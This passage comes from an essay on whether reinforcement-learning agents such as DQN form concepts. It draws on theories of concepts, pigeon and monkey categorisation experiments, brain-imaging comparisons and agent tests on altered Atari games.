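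The screens on which a given action is best form a convex region in this layer even if the network has learned nothing. Tětková and colleagues prove the corresponding result for classifiers. Researchers should therefore compare screens that have equal values but need different actions, and should also test earlier layers and an untrained copy of the network.

"Worth about 8" can easily pass the convexity test if we treat value as a one-dimensional domain, like temperature, because the interval from 7.5 to 8.5 is convex. But that makes "worth about 8" a property like LUKEWARM, not a concept like APPLE, which links regions in several domains. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) interprets a vision network's activity in terms of convex regions and takes their extreme points as prototypes. A group of the most valuable screens might have a prototype of that kind, but a group worth about 8 is much less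 likely to, because that value lies in the middle of the scale.

### Theories

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that lists of features leave out people's understanding of how the features are related. On their account, often called the "theory theory", concepts are embedded in beliefs about causes and explanations. People found it easier to learn about an imaginary disease that combined dizziness with earaches than one that combined dizziness with weight gain, presumably because they could think of a cause for the first pair.

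Frank Keil told children a story in which someone shaved off part of a raccoon's fur, dyed the rest black, added a white stripe and put a sac of smelly liquid inside its body. Most of the younger children said the animal was now a skunk, but most of the older ones said it was still a raccoon. The older children seem to have relied on an idea of what makes an animal the kind it is. In the same tradition, Susan Carey has studied how children's concepts of alive and dead develop along with their understanding of biology.

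The account is less precise than its rivals. As Khalidi points out, its defenders must explain how much someone's theory can change before the concept becomes a different one. Thomas Blanchard also argues, in a reply to Machery, that Keil's children may have drawn on background knowledge that is not part of the concept, because they were under no time pressure. In a similar experiment with adults, the effect disappeared when people had to answer quickly.

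DQN has no theory of Space Invaders in this sense. Its value estimates depend on causes, since a shot that is about to hit an invader will raise the score, but it keeps no separate record of what causes what. A version of Keil's test would keep the game's appearance but change how it works, for example by making the bunkers useless against enemy shots. A human player who learned this would immediately see that hiding behind them was pointless, while DQN would value hiding as before until further training changed its estimates.

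The Crafter agent comes closer, since it usually predicted the most reward when it had an iron pickaxe and a diamond was nearby. We would expect this from an agent that understood what pickaxes are for, but the agent may only have learned that the combination tends to come before a reward.

### When things share only a consequence

Prototypes, exemplars and theories explain why things belong together in terms of their features or origins. But two screens that each have a value of about 8 may have nothing in common except how many points are likely to follow.

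A prototype is supposed to help explain how people recognise a new member of a group. Counting "leads to about 8 points" as a shared feature doesn't help explain this, because the agent can't see directly that a screen will lead to 8 points. It must infer this from what the screen shows, which may be quite different from one member to the next. Allowing such features would also mean that any group of things has a shared feature, even if it is only that someone has put them in the group.

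A shared consequence also supports fewer inferences than a shared cause. The ancestry of skunks helps explain their stripes, their smell and their young, so what we learn about one skunk is probably true of others. Influenza and a sprained ankle might each keep someone off work for a week, which gives an employer a good reason to group them together. But a doctor who finds a better treatment for influenza doesn't learn anything from it about treating sprained ankles.

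Accounts that rely on similarity face a further problem, because similarity can explain a grouping only if we can measure it independently of that grouping. Nosofsky measured it from the mistakes of people who had never learned the categories. If we instead train a network to predict value, find that it represents screens worth 8 close together, and say that it groups them because they are similar, our argument is circular. In the small grid world that Albers and colleagues studied, training made the distances between states follow their action values.

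To avoid circular reasoning, researchers could measure the distances between screens in an untrained copy of the network. Prototype or exemplar theory might explain groups of screens that are already close together there. If training has brought two very different screens together, their similarity results from the grouping and can't be the original reason for it.

Nosofsky and Johansen argue that human judgments of similarity also change with context, because people shift their attention between dimensions and become more or less sensitive to differences. They use this to explain, with exemplars alone, many results that other psychologists had attributed to rules or prototypes. So it is too simple to say that people perceive similarities first and then form categories.

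But the semicircle model limits how much a task can change similarity. Attention can only stretch or shrink the existing dimensions, and its shares must add up to 1. If two semicircles differ in both size and angle, no division of attention can reduce the distance between them to zero. DQN's training, by contrast, can create new dimensions in the hidden layers and, if the reward makes this useful, discard almost every visible difference between two screens.

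### One word for several kinds of knowledge

Machery concludes that psychologists should probably stop talking about concepts, since each account explains some experiments better than the others do. He starts from a definition that he thinks captures how psychologists already use the word. On this definition, a concept of dogs is a body of information about dogs in long-term memory that a person uses by default in most or all higher mental abilities, such as categorising, reasoning, planning and understanding language. "By default" means that the information comes to mind without special prompting. For example, people agree that a cheetah can outrun a man because they don't think of newborn cheetahs or cheetahs with arthritis.

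Machery argues that for most categories, people have a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory, and use all three by default. The three contain different types of information, often work through different processes and probably arise through different kinds of learning. He concludes that they have too little in common to form a *natural kind*, a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of some common mechanism. In his view, scientists should drop a term that doesn't pick out a natural kind, unless it is useful enough to make up for the confusion it causes. He thinks "concept" isn't useful enough, because it leads psychologists to look for general properties that concepts don't have.

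Defenders of hybrid theories reply that the prototype, the exemplars and the theory are parts of a single concept. Machery answers that the parts of one concept should not lead someone to conflicting judgements that they regard as equally authoritative. He and Selja Seppälä found that many people accept both that tomatoes are "in a sense" a fruit and that "in a sense" they are not. Across the pairs of sentences tested, between 20 and 80 per cent of participants accepted both. This is fairly weak evidence, since the words "in a sense" encourage people to look for a second meaning. In *Evidence of coordination*, Andrea Scarantino agrees with Machery that no single body of information does everything psychologists expect of a concept, but argues that his standard for the parts of a concept is too strict.

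Other critics dispute the definition or the differences between the kinds. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, sees no good reason to limit concepts to information that people use by default, because what comes to mind may vary with the situation. He thinks the organisation of information in memory matters more than its type. In another reply to Machery, David Danks argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories are all special cases of one mathematical framework, graphical models, which represent how features depend on one another. That would unify the calculations but would not by itself show that people learn or store the three in the same way.

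Pluralists keep the term "concept" while accepting that it covers several kinds of thing. Weiskopf (2009), in *The plurality of concepts*, holds that context determines which kind a person uses. In *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, Weiskopf adds that the kinds belong together because of what they do, just as spring-driven and quartz clocks do. Vision may also use prototypes, but conceptual prototypes differ in that they can combine freely with other concepts and represent categories that are not perceptual. Psychologists could not mark this difference if they spoke only of prototypes.

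Machery requires a concept to be available to many processes, so his definition excludes DQN, whatever kind of knowledge it has. DQN uses what it has learned about a screen only to estimate action values and choose a move. Machery would call such information "proprietary", meaning that only one process uses it. A language model meets his condition much more easily, because it can use what it has learned about dogs to classify a description, answer a question or plan a story. The value axis in Qwen3-8B also affected several kinds of task, though it represents how well things are going, not a category such as dogs.

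If we drop the requirement of wide use, we can ask about each kind of knowledge separately. DQN has something like the weighted sum of a prototype model, but it has no causal theory and no exemplars that it consults during play. An agent that looked up past screens would have exemplars, and a model-based agent might have the beginnings of a theory. On Machery's view, once we have these answers, there is no further question of whether the agent "really" has concepts. We would also learn little about the other kinds of knowledge from evidence for one. For example, an agent could have excellent exemplars and still be unable to work out what would happen if the bunkers stopped working.

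A pluralist can still ask whether any of this knowledge functions as a concept. Weiskopf expects concepts to combine in open-ended ways, to bring together information from different domains and to be largely independent of what the thinker is perceiving. One reason to count the group of screens worth about 8 as a concept is that its members aren't united by a perceptual quality. But when DQN plays, its activity depends entirely on the last four frames, so it can't represent a promising screen that isn't in its input.

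## Categories formed by shared outcomes in animals and people

Like DQN, a pigeon that pecks at some pictures and ignores others has learned from reward alone and can't explain what the pictures have in common. Psychologists have therefore looked for behaviour that would show whether an animal has formed a category or only learned many separate responses.

### Photographs of people

In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons hundreds of colour photographs. Pecking a key could bring food only when the photograph contained a person. The people appeared alone or in groups, close up or far away, and were sometimes only partly visible. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) recall that the birds learned quickly and could also sort photographs they had never seen.

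Herrnstein and Loveland suggested that the birds learned so easily because they already had a concept of people. The birds' success with new photographs shows that they had not just memorised the old ones, but there is a simpler explanation than an existing concept. Soto and Wasserman's *Error-Driven Learning in Visual Categorization and Object Recognition* treats each photograph as a set of visual elements, some of which also occur in other photographs of the same category. The bird predicts the outcome by combining what it expects from each element, then adjusts these expectations according to how wrong the prediction was. This adjustment is much like the correction in Q-learning. The model explains a wide range of results on how animals sort photographs.

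As a rough illustration, suppose that each photograph of a person has one element shared by all such photographs and one unique to it. Food is worth 1, and after each photograph the bird adjusts what it expects from each element present by a tenth of the error in its total expectation. A bird that sees 12 different photographs once each comes to expect 0.72 from the shared element. A bird that sees one photograph 12 times always sees the same two elements together, so it comes to expect 0.47 from each. The first bird will therefore expect more from a new photograph of a person.

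Real pigeons show a similar pattern. Urcuioli's *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence* describes birds that learned to sort pictures by pecking a different key for each category. They sorted new pictures very accurately after training with 12 pictures per category, but no better than chance after training with only one per category.

### An arbitrary division of trees

William Vaughan's 1988 experiment tested whether pigeons can form a category without shared visual elements. He arbitrarily divided 40 slides of trees into two sets of 20 and rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at only one set. Once they had learned this, he switched the reward to the other set, and he went on reversing the rule many times.

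Goodman (2011), in *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)*, recounts that accuracy in the first 40 trials after a reversal started low and gradually rose over successive reversals. Eventually, the birds needed to see the new outcome for only a few slides before they changed how they responded to the rest. The slides in each set shared only a history of bringing food at the same times, not a distinctive appearance.

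Critics objected that the birds might have learned the outcomes of each slide separately. A bird would then use a surprising outcome only to work out which of two memorised lists now applies. A bird that relied on such lists would need many reversals with a new set of slides before it could switch quickly.

Hosokawa, Honda and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories during group reversal*, tested this with two macaque monkeys. Four abstract figures predicted orange juice and four predicted salty water, and the monkeys had to lick only for the juice. After more than 300 sessions with familiar figures, both monkeys always made a mistake on the first trial after an unannounced reversal, but one got the other seven figures right in 87 per cent of sessions and the other did so in 91 per cent.

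The monkeys then saw eight new figures and needed about two and a half rounds through the set to learn the outcomes. When these outcomes first reversed, the monkeys took an average of 2.4 and 2.0 rounds to complete their first perfect round. The minimum is two, because the first round always includes a mistake.

This makes memorised lists an unlikely explanation, but the monkeys could have learned a general rule such as "after a surprise, do the opposite". They would then need to remember only the outcome for each of the eight figures and whether the outcomes were currently reversed. Hosokawa and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory, but find it less likely as the number of figures grows. With up to 20 figures, the monkeys took longer to learn the outcomes but did not do significantly worse after a reversal. However, the "do the opposite" rule is as easy to apply to 20 figures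 as to eight.

The monkeys needed about four rounds to recover when the reversal came straight after their first perfect round, compared with two when they had four extra rounds of practice first. Hosokawa and colleagues infer that monkeys learn the individual outcomes first and then link the figures. But the monkeys may still have been unsure of some outcomes after a single perfect round, which would have slowed their recovery whichever method they used.

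### When a new lesson spreads

In *acquired equivalence*, an animal treats things that have shared an outcome or a response as related, and applies what it later learns about one to the others. Suppose the hospital installs a button in every room, and the robot learns in the lobby that pressing it brings 3 points. If the robot then presses the button on its first visit to the kitchen but not on its first visit to the storeroom, this is a sign that it has connected the kitchen with the lobby. Heading for the charger from both the lobby and the kitchen would not show this, because the robot learned what to do in each room separately. The robot also can't pass the button test by reversing an old response, because it has no old response to the button.

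*Associative Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and Urcuioli, 2014) describes a similar test that Wasserman and colleagues gave to pigeons in 1992. The birds first learned to peck one key for pictures of cars or people and another for chairs or flowers. Some of them then learned to peck one new key for cars and a different new key for flowers. Finally, they saw all four kinds of picture with the new keys. They chose correctly 87 per cent of the time for the kinds they had practised with these keys and 72 per cent for the others; chance was 50 per cent. So a bird that had learned a new response to cars also tended to give it to people.

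This test is strong because no one rewarded the birds for pecking a new key at pictures of people. Resemblance is also a poor explanation, since people don't look more like cars than like flowers.

Learning a common response doesn't always make pictures interchangeable, though. Behaviorist Book Club, a site that summarises research on behaviour, describes pigeons that learned to classify 48 pictures and then learned new responses to four of them. They mostly kept giving their original responses to the other 44.

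The psychologist Murray Sidman proposed a stricter standard. Someone who has learned to match A to B and B to C should also be able to match each item to itself, B to A, and A to C without further training. People with language usually manage this, but pigeons generally fail to match B to A or A to C. Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues instead used repeated reversals to teach four pigeons which patterns of lights went together in *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*. Two of the birds then linked a pair of patterns they had not learned to link directly.

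### What links the members of a group

Pigeons seem to form a common representation of things that share a response. In experiments reviewed by Zentall and colleagues, pigeons learned to choose one key after a red light or vertical lines, and another key after a green light or horizontal lines. The birds took longer to relearn the correct choices for the lines when only those choices were reversed than when the choices for the colours were reversed too. Reversing only the lines breaks up the pairs of red with vertical and green with horizontal, which reversing everything preserves. There was no such difference for the colours, perhaps because the birds remembered the lines as if they were colours. Other pigeons found it harder to learn that only one member of such a pair brought food than to learn that both or neither did.

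The early learning theorist Clark Hull suggested that all the stimuli in a group call to mind the same expected event. If red and vertical lines both make a pigeon expect to peck a certain key, the pigeon can attach a new response to that expectation and use the response for both stimuli. But Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf found just as much transfer when pigeons learned the new response first, before they had any common expectation to attach it to. The birds must therefore have linked the stimuli in some other way.

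Some pigeons have grouped pictures that had only the value of their outcomes in common, as Sotala's argument would predict. In *Superordinate Category Formation in Pigeons*, Astley and Wasserman (1999) trained pigeons with four kinds of picture. Food came after 1 second for one kind and after 15 seconds for another. For the other two, it came with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. If we discount food by a factor of 0.9 per second, certain food in 1 second is worth as much as a 90 per cent chance of food now. Food in 15 seconds is worth 0.21 times as much as food now, which is closer to the value of a 10 per cent chance than a 90 per cent chance.

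The birds then learned to give one response to a kind of picture with a good outcome and a different response to a kind with a poor outcome. When Astley and Wasserman tested all four kinds, the birds extended these responses to the other two according to whether their outcomes were relatively good or bad. The exact delay or probability didn't seem to matter.

Astley, Peissig and Wasserman (2001), in *Superordinate Categorization Via Learned Stimulus Equivalence*, found that responses also spread from pictures that predicted different numbers of food pellets to pictures that predicted different delays. But the pellets could not replace the pictures as signals for the response. The researchers concluded that the pictures were more likely linked by a motivational or emotional state than by an accurate representation of the food.

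The link can also be something other than value. Miller and colleagues gave pigeons the same food after every correct choice, but preceded it with a blue light for one choice and a tone for the other. These pigeons were better at remembering the correct choice over a delay than pigeons for which the light and tone were unrelated to the choice. They must have learned something about the outcome besides its value, as Tindell's salt-deprived rats did.

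### The same test for an artificial agent

To test an agent for acquired equivalence, researchers could choose two promising states and two unpromising ones that all look different. After the agent had learned their values, they would add a new action and teach the agent whether to use it in one state from each pair. They would then switch learning off and test the agent in the other two states. A second agent would learn with the pairs rearranged, to check that the results didn't depend on how the states looked.

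A network like DQN could pass this test fairly easily. Suppose that only the weights for the new action change and that they start at zero. If h(s) is the activity in the last hidden layer for state s, a correction in s changes the predicted value of the new action in another state t by

α × error × (h(s) · h(t))

For example, suppose the step size α is 0.1, the error is 10 and the activity in s is (2, 1). The new action's weights become (2, 1). If the other promising state has activity (2, 0), the action gets a value of 4 there, but only 1 in an unpromising state with activity (0, 1). So if training has given promising states overlapping patterns of activity, what the agent learns about an action in one of them will carry over to the others without any further mechanism.

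Such a result would still be interesting, because a table of separate values can't produce it. But it would not show that the agent applied the lesson to the right states, since Albers and colleagues found that a layer organised by old action values can be a poor basis for learning new ones. A stricter test would use states with equal values but different consequences and check whether the agent applied the lesson only where it was true.

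*How do we generalize? (2021)* describes a task by Pan and colleagues that could serve this purpose. Subjects first learn which pictures belong together by choosing a sequence from the same group. They then learn that one picture predicts a large reward, and are tested on whether they expect the same from the rest of its group. In the first stage, correct sequences from either group bring a reward, so an agent that grouped pictures only by value would have no basis for separating the two groups.

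Vaughan's reversals would be harder for DQN. Unless the last four frames show which rule is in force, it can adapt to a reversal only by changing its weights. It might learn to do this quickly if repeated reversals led the network to respond to all the slides in a set with similar activity. An agent with a longer memory could instead keep track of the current rule, so researchers would have to check that it, too, was not just using the "do the opposite" strategy.

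Researchers have given equivalence tests to neural networks. In *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations (2025)*, scores depended significantly on how the wrong options were arranged during training, because a learner can do well by learning which options to reject. The complex networks performed much like a purely associative model, so they too may have relied on individual associations. Behaviorist Book Club reports that Johansson (2025) built an AI system that learned to treat new pairs as equivalent without extra training.

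### Things to save from a burning house

People can form categories from a purpose alone. One example from Lawrence Barsalou's 1983 work on "ad hoc" categories is things to save from a burning house, such as children, pets, photograph albums and cash. Barsalou found that people regard some members of these categories as more typical than others, as they do with common categories like fruit. But ad hoc categories are much less well established in memory, and people find it harder to identify the category from its members.

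Barsalou later found that the best examples of a goal-based category are often the ones that serve the goal best. The ideal food to eat on a diet has no calories, even if most diet foods have some. In such categories, a better example can be a more valuable one, which is not true of apples. A group like "screens where firing leads to reward" might therefore have typical members in this sense, even if it has no ordinary prototype.

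But someone whose house has never burned down can work out what to save, because they already have concepts of children and albums and know what fire does to them. The category depends on a goal, but the person forms it by thinking, without first experiencing the outcome.

People also show acquired equivalence when no difference in value is involved. In *Acquired Equivalence and Distinctiveness in Human Discrimination Learning*, Hall, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) taught people to associate geometrical figures with colours or verbal labels. Each figure then signalled one of two movements. People did better if figures with the same colour or label needed the same movement. The colours and labels could then prompt the movements on their own, as we would expect if people had recalled each figure's colour or label when they saw it.

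It is less clear whether such learning makes things look more alike. In 1994, Robert Goldstone trained people to sort squares by size or brightness and tested how well they could tell the squares apart. They became better at distinguishing squares from different categories, but squares from the same category did not become harder to tell apart on the dimension that defined the category. So people can learn to treat things alike without losing the ability to see the difference, whereas DQN can lose distinctions that don't affect its predictions.

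### Brain activity during Atari games

The brain also represents states that aren't currently visible. In a 2016 study by Nicolas Schuck and colleagues, people looked at overlapping images of a face and a house and judged the age of one of them. Which one they had to judge depended partly on the previous trial, so they couldn't tell from the picture alone. The researchers could read this hidden information from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead. This is a state representation in the reinforcement learning sense, because it includes information the person needs for the task but can't currently see.

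Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) directly compared the brain with DQN in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*. They scanned six people while they played Pong, the driving game Enduro and Space Invaders for 90 minutes per game. They then fed the same screens to DQNs that had learned the games independently, and tested how well activity in the four hidden layers predicted activity in each part of the brain.

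The DQN layers predicted activity along a pathway from visual areas through the parietal cortex to areas that control movement. They predicted this activity better than simpler descriptions of the screen did in all but one participant. They also did better than a DQN trained on a different game and a network that had only learned to compress the screens, though both predicted brain activity fairly well. Much of the match therefore doesn't depend on having learned the values in that particular game.

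The last two hidden layers explained the most activity that the other models missed. In Pong, these layers also reflected the positions of the ball and paddles. The similarity between screens in these layers correlated with the similarity in those positions at 0.53 and 0.55, compared with 0.06 for the raw pixels.

Cross and colleagues also looked for brain areas whose activity is little affected by irrelevant details. In Enduro, the colours change with the weather and time of day, but the driver's task stays mostly the same. The parts of DQN that best predicted parietal activity tended to be insensitive to these changes, while those that best predicted activity in early visual areas were more sensitive. This suggests that the parietal cortex represents a car blocking the driver's path similarly by day and by night.

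Cross and colleagues treated the number of invaders in Space Invaders as an irrelevant detail because it had little effect on what players did. But it affects the value DQN predicts, so a brain area that ignores the number of invaders groups screens by which action to take rather than by value.

### Concepts or only discrimination

How far this shows that pigeons have concepts depends on the standard for having one. In 1950, Keller and Schoenfeld defined a concept as generalising within classes and discriminating between them. Pigeons easily meet that standard, and so does DQN if it assigns similar values to new screens of the same kind.

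In 1990, Herrnstein distinguished five levels: discrimination, sorting by rote, sorting that extends to new examples, concepts and abstract relations. According to Jitsumori and colleagues, he counted a category as a concept if the effects of changing the outcome for some members spread to the others more than their resemblance could explain. Stephen Lea had proposed a similar standard in 1984. The pigeons that sorted photographs of people reached the third level, and the experiment with slides of trees tested for the fourth.

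These levels may not form a simple hierarchy. Goodman tested four pigeons that could tell whether two pictures, even new ones, were the same or different. This is an abstract relation, the highest of Herrnstein's levels. But when Goodman reversed the correct responses, the birds got only about 30 per cent right in the first session of 100 trials, and their first-session accuracy did not improve significantly over eight reversals. They had far less practice with reversals than Vaughan's birds, but they could clearly use a relation without being able to change their response to it quickly.

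Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes argued in 1994 that the main theories of concepts are so closely tied to human language that it isn't clear what it would mean for an animal without language to have a concept. If they are right, better experiments on pigeons won't settle whether pigeons have concepts until someone explains what that claim means. The challenge is fair, but researchers can meet part of it by stating exactly which ability they are testing, such as the spread of a new response.

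Colin Allen and Marc Hauser accepted that animals might have concepts, but they didn't think the ability to discriminate was enough to show it. In 1991, they pointed out that ants remove dead nestmates because of a chemical the bodies give off, and will also carry away a live ant with the chemical on it. The ants can normally separate the dead from the living, but they don't seem to have a concept of death. An animal with that concept should be able to use other evidence and override a misleading cue.

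Researchers could give this test to an artificial agent, for example by changing one cue and keeping the rest of the situation the same. Herrnstein's standard also applies to machines, because it concerns only how learning about one thing extends to others. Testing machines has an advantage, because researchers can compare the agent with an untrained copy to find out how much of this extension comes from resemblance.

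Allen later suggested that another sign of having a concept is that an animal can notice some of its own sorting mistakes and learn to sort better as a result. Q-learning agents also correct their own estimates in training, but they can only detect mistakes in predicting reward this way. If the Seaquest agent mistook a diver for an enemy and the score still turned out as predicted, training would not correct the mistake.

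## Concepts as parts that recombine in thought

A pigeon that extends a new response from cars to people has linked two kinds of picture, but may be unable to use the link for anything else. Someone with the concept of a car can think that a car is red, that it needs petrol or that nobody should have parked it there. Many philosophers regard this ability to combine a concept with others as essential. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a stronger mainstream view, that abstract concepts that combine are necessary and sufficient for genuine thought.

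### What the demanding accounts require

Ried and colleagues illustrate Gareth Evans's generality constraint with six concepts. Anyone who has the concepts RED, BLUE, HEAVY, VAN, HOUSE and GUITAR must be able to think of a red van, a blue house, a heavy guitar and the six other pairings of a quality with a thing. The constraint doesn't require "red blue" or "house guitar", because they break the rules for combining concepts. A person who could think of red only as part of "big red car" would not have the concept RED.

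Peter Carruthers accepts a weaker condition that requires only partial recombination. Even so, he denies that the Australian digger wasp has the concept of length. The wasp uses its own body to measure the sand towers it builds, so it is sensitive to length in this one task, but it doesn't combine length with enough other things.

Jerry Fodor argued that thoughts are *compositional*, meaning that the content of a thought depends only on what its parts mean and how they fit together. He used this to explain why a person with a finite brain can understand an unlimited number of new thoughts, and why anyone who can think that the nurse called the doctor can also think that the doctor called the nurse. On this view, each concept must contribute the same meaning to every thought in which it occurs.

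Prototypes don't seem to combine in this way. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish might be a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish. Fodor concluded that concepts aren't prototypes and defended *atomism*, the view that a concept like PET has no parts. The goldfish example is good evidence that prototypes don't combine by a simple rule, but concepts could still have structure, because a concept could include both a prototype and whatever the concept contributes to thoughts.

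Elisabeth Camp requires less recombination than Evans but adds another condition. In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), she argues that thinkers with concepts can form many of the possible combinations, and can do so when the things they are thinking about aren't present, which she calls *stimulus independence*. For example, a nurse on the bus home can wonder whether the charger in the ward still works. DQN fails this condition because it responds only to its current input, however well its representations combine.

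Nicholas Shea's account of concepts helps explain why thinking about absent things is so useful. In *Concepts as plug & play devices* (2022), he defines concepts as the recombinable parts of conscious, deliberate thought, such as the concept of marriage in Darwin's question "shall I marry?" Concepts also give deliberate thought access to information in other mental systems. In one series of experiments, people who tried to work out by reasoning when water would spill from a tipped glass usually got it wrong, but people who imagined tipping the glass got it right.

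Shea bases his model on how rats plan routes. Each *place cell* in a rat's hippocampus is active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another. To plan a route, the brain temporarily disconnects these cells from the senses, runs through several possible routes and then reconnects the cells to guide movement. Shea calls a representation "plug and play" if the brain can use it offline like this. Concepts are plug and play too, but unlike place cells, they also fit into the structure of a thought.

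In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) counts reinforcement learning among the special-purpose systems that concepts draw on, because it estimates the values of actions and outcomes. For example, when a nurse considers working on Christmas Day, her concept of Christmas may bring to mind how good or bad that would be. On Shea's view, her concept gives her access to this estimate of value but is distinct from it.

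### An argument against grouping by value

These accounts suggest a simple argument that groups of equally valuable states are not concepts:

1. Concepts are the parts of thoughts.
2. The parts of a thought can recombine to form other thoughts.
3. The value of a whole state has no parts to recombine.
4. So grouping states by value is not enough for having a concept.

Whether concepts are parts of thoughts is partly a matter of definition. Shea stipulates that they are, to fix his topic. Machery defines a concept as a body of information, which doesn't have to be part of any thought. Someone who uses the word in Machery's sense could agree with Shea about how thinking works and still reject the conclusion. The broader claim that all thought requires concepts is also doubtful. A rat that compares two routes before setting off is doing something like thinking, and Shea accepts that animals can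 run such simulations without concepts in his sense.

It is also unclear how freely thoughts recombine, even in people. Replying to critics in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea says that free recombination need not be a defining condition of concepts. He picks out concepts by example, as the elements of the thoughts people have when they deliberate. If these elements turned out to combine only in limited ways, with some clever system of inferences making up for it, Shea says we would have been wrong about a property of concepts, and the corrected theory would still be about the same things. But this makes little difference to the argument, because a grouping that combines with nothing would fail a much weaker condition too.

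The claim about value is less convincing, because it confuses having parts with being a part. On Fodor's view, RED has no parts either, but it is a concept because it can be part of RED VAN. Likewise, whether "worth about 8" is a concept depends on whether it can combine with anything, not on whether the number 8 has parts. In people it can combine, since someone can think that the boat is worth as much as the house, or that the house would be worth less without its garden.

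DQN can recombine parts only in a very limited way, by assigning a value to any pairing of an action with a screen. It can't compare the current screen with one that isn't present, or work out what would make the current screen more valuable.

Even with this correction, the argument applies only to the value itself. A network calculates the value from earlier patterns of activity, and these may have parts that recombine. The Crafter agent's predictions, for example, depended on the combination of a nearby diamond and an iron pickaxe. So the argument shows that grouping by value isn't enough for having a concept, in the sense of a part of thought, but not that an agent trained on value has no concepts.

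### If the ship fired downwards

The commenter who asked Sotala about an upside-down Space Invaders was in effect proposing a test for such parts. An agent with separate concepts of a ship, a shot and an invader could have these beliefs:

- Pressing the fire button makes a shot leave the ship.
- The ship's shots travel up the screen.
- A shot from the ship that touches an invader destroys it and earns points.
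- A shot from an invader that touches the ship costs a life.

If the ship is at the top and fires down at the invaders, the agent has to change only its belief about the direction of its shots. It can then work out that it still has to line up with an invader before firing and dodge incoming shots, which now come from below.

A more revealing version would leave the ship at the bottom and make its shots travel down, where there are no invaders to hit. An agent with separate concepts would realise after one shot that firing is useless and concentrate on dodging. DQN would give the opening screen the same action values as before, because the screen hasn't changed. Without further training, it would keep firing whenever the screen looked like one on which firing used to earn points.

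An agent's success on either version would be good evidence of separate concepts only if the agent had never practised that version. Otherwise, it might have just learned a second set of responses.

### Tests on altered games

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of this kind on Breakout in *Schema Networks*. Their agent learns rules about causes and effects instead of values. For example, a rule might be that a ball moving down into the paddle will bounce up. Several rules can predict the same event, and each can apply to any object that meets its conditions. To choose an action, the agent picks a reward that seems reachable and works backwards through the rules to find how to get it.

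Kansky and colleagues compared it with A3C, a model-free method that learns a policy and value estimates. Neither agent trained further on the altered games.

| Change to Breakout | Schema Network | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.4 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 35.2 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Target that moves when hit | 21.4 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
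| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −0.1 | −39.4 | −17.5 |

In the last column, A3C also received information about which pixels belonged to which kind of object. This helped with the higher paddle and the juggling but not with the wall or the moving target. So an agent can have objects in its input without learning reusable rules.

The Schema Network had a large advantage, though, because its designers gave it the objects and their positions. Its success shows how useful recombinable parts are when the game changes, but leaves open whether an agent could learn such parts from pixels and reward.

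*HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games, made by changing the game's memory while it runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used an expanded set to compare agents with people. It tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, and 128 people on 15 games, with one variation per game. Most of the changes were meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty the same. The table gives scores before and after some of the changes for DQN, for people, and for IMPALA, a later method with a larger network.

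| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders: bunkers three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
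| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Blüml and colleagues compare such different scores by subtracting the random-play score in each version and calculating the percentage change in the difference. In Space Invaders, random play scores 138 points in the original and 126 with the bunkers moved. DQN's advantage over random play falls from 4,035 points to 349, a drop of 91 per cent. The human advantage rises from 100 points to 161, an increase of 61 per cent.

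The researchers can explain why DQN loses badly at Pong when the computer opponent stands still. The opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position reveals the ball's height. Earlier work found that agents learn to use this cue, which disappears when the opponent stops moving. Maps of which parts of the screen affect an agent's choices highlight the ball and both paddles, which gives the false impression that the agent is tracking the ball as a human player would. An agent with a separate concept of the ball could have ignored the opponent and watched the ball.

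The results for Kangaroo are harder to interpret. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey and can earn points by punching monkeys on the way. According to Blüml and colleagues, agents prioritize attacking enemies over rescuing the joey. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe but also removes a source of points. The collapse may therefore be better evidence of what training rewarded than of whether the agent could recombine what it knew.

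The comparison with people also has several weaknesses. People always played the altered version last, after about half an hour of practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The instructions for Freeway told players that the cars had stopped. Many of the players were far from expert. In Space Invaders, DQN still outscored people after its performance collapsed, and people improved by only 49 points.

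Agents don't always fail. IMPALA lost only about 28 per cent of its score when the bunkers moved, and the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap. DQN did slightly better at Breakout when all the bricks were red. But IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people also played, so a larger network didn't solve the problem.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received objects instead of the full picture. Changing colours had little effect on these agents, and two kinds that saw only the outlines of objects scored 12 on the altered Pong, while an ordinary PPO agent scored −15. But most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in performance, so, as with A3C, knowing which objects were on the screen was not enough to handle them.

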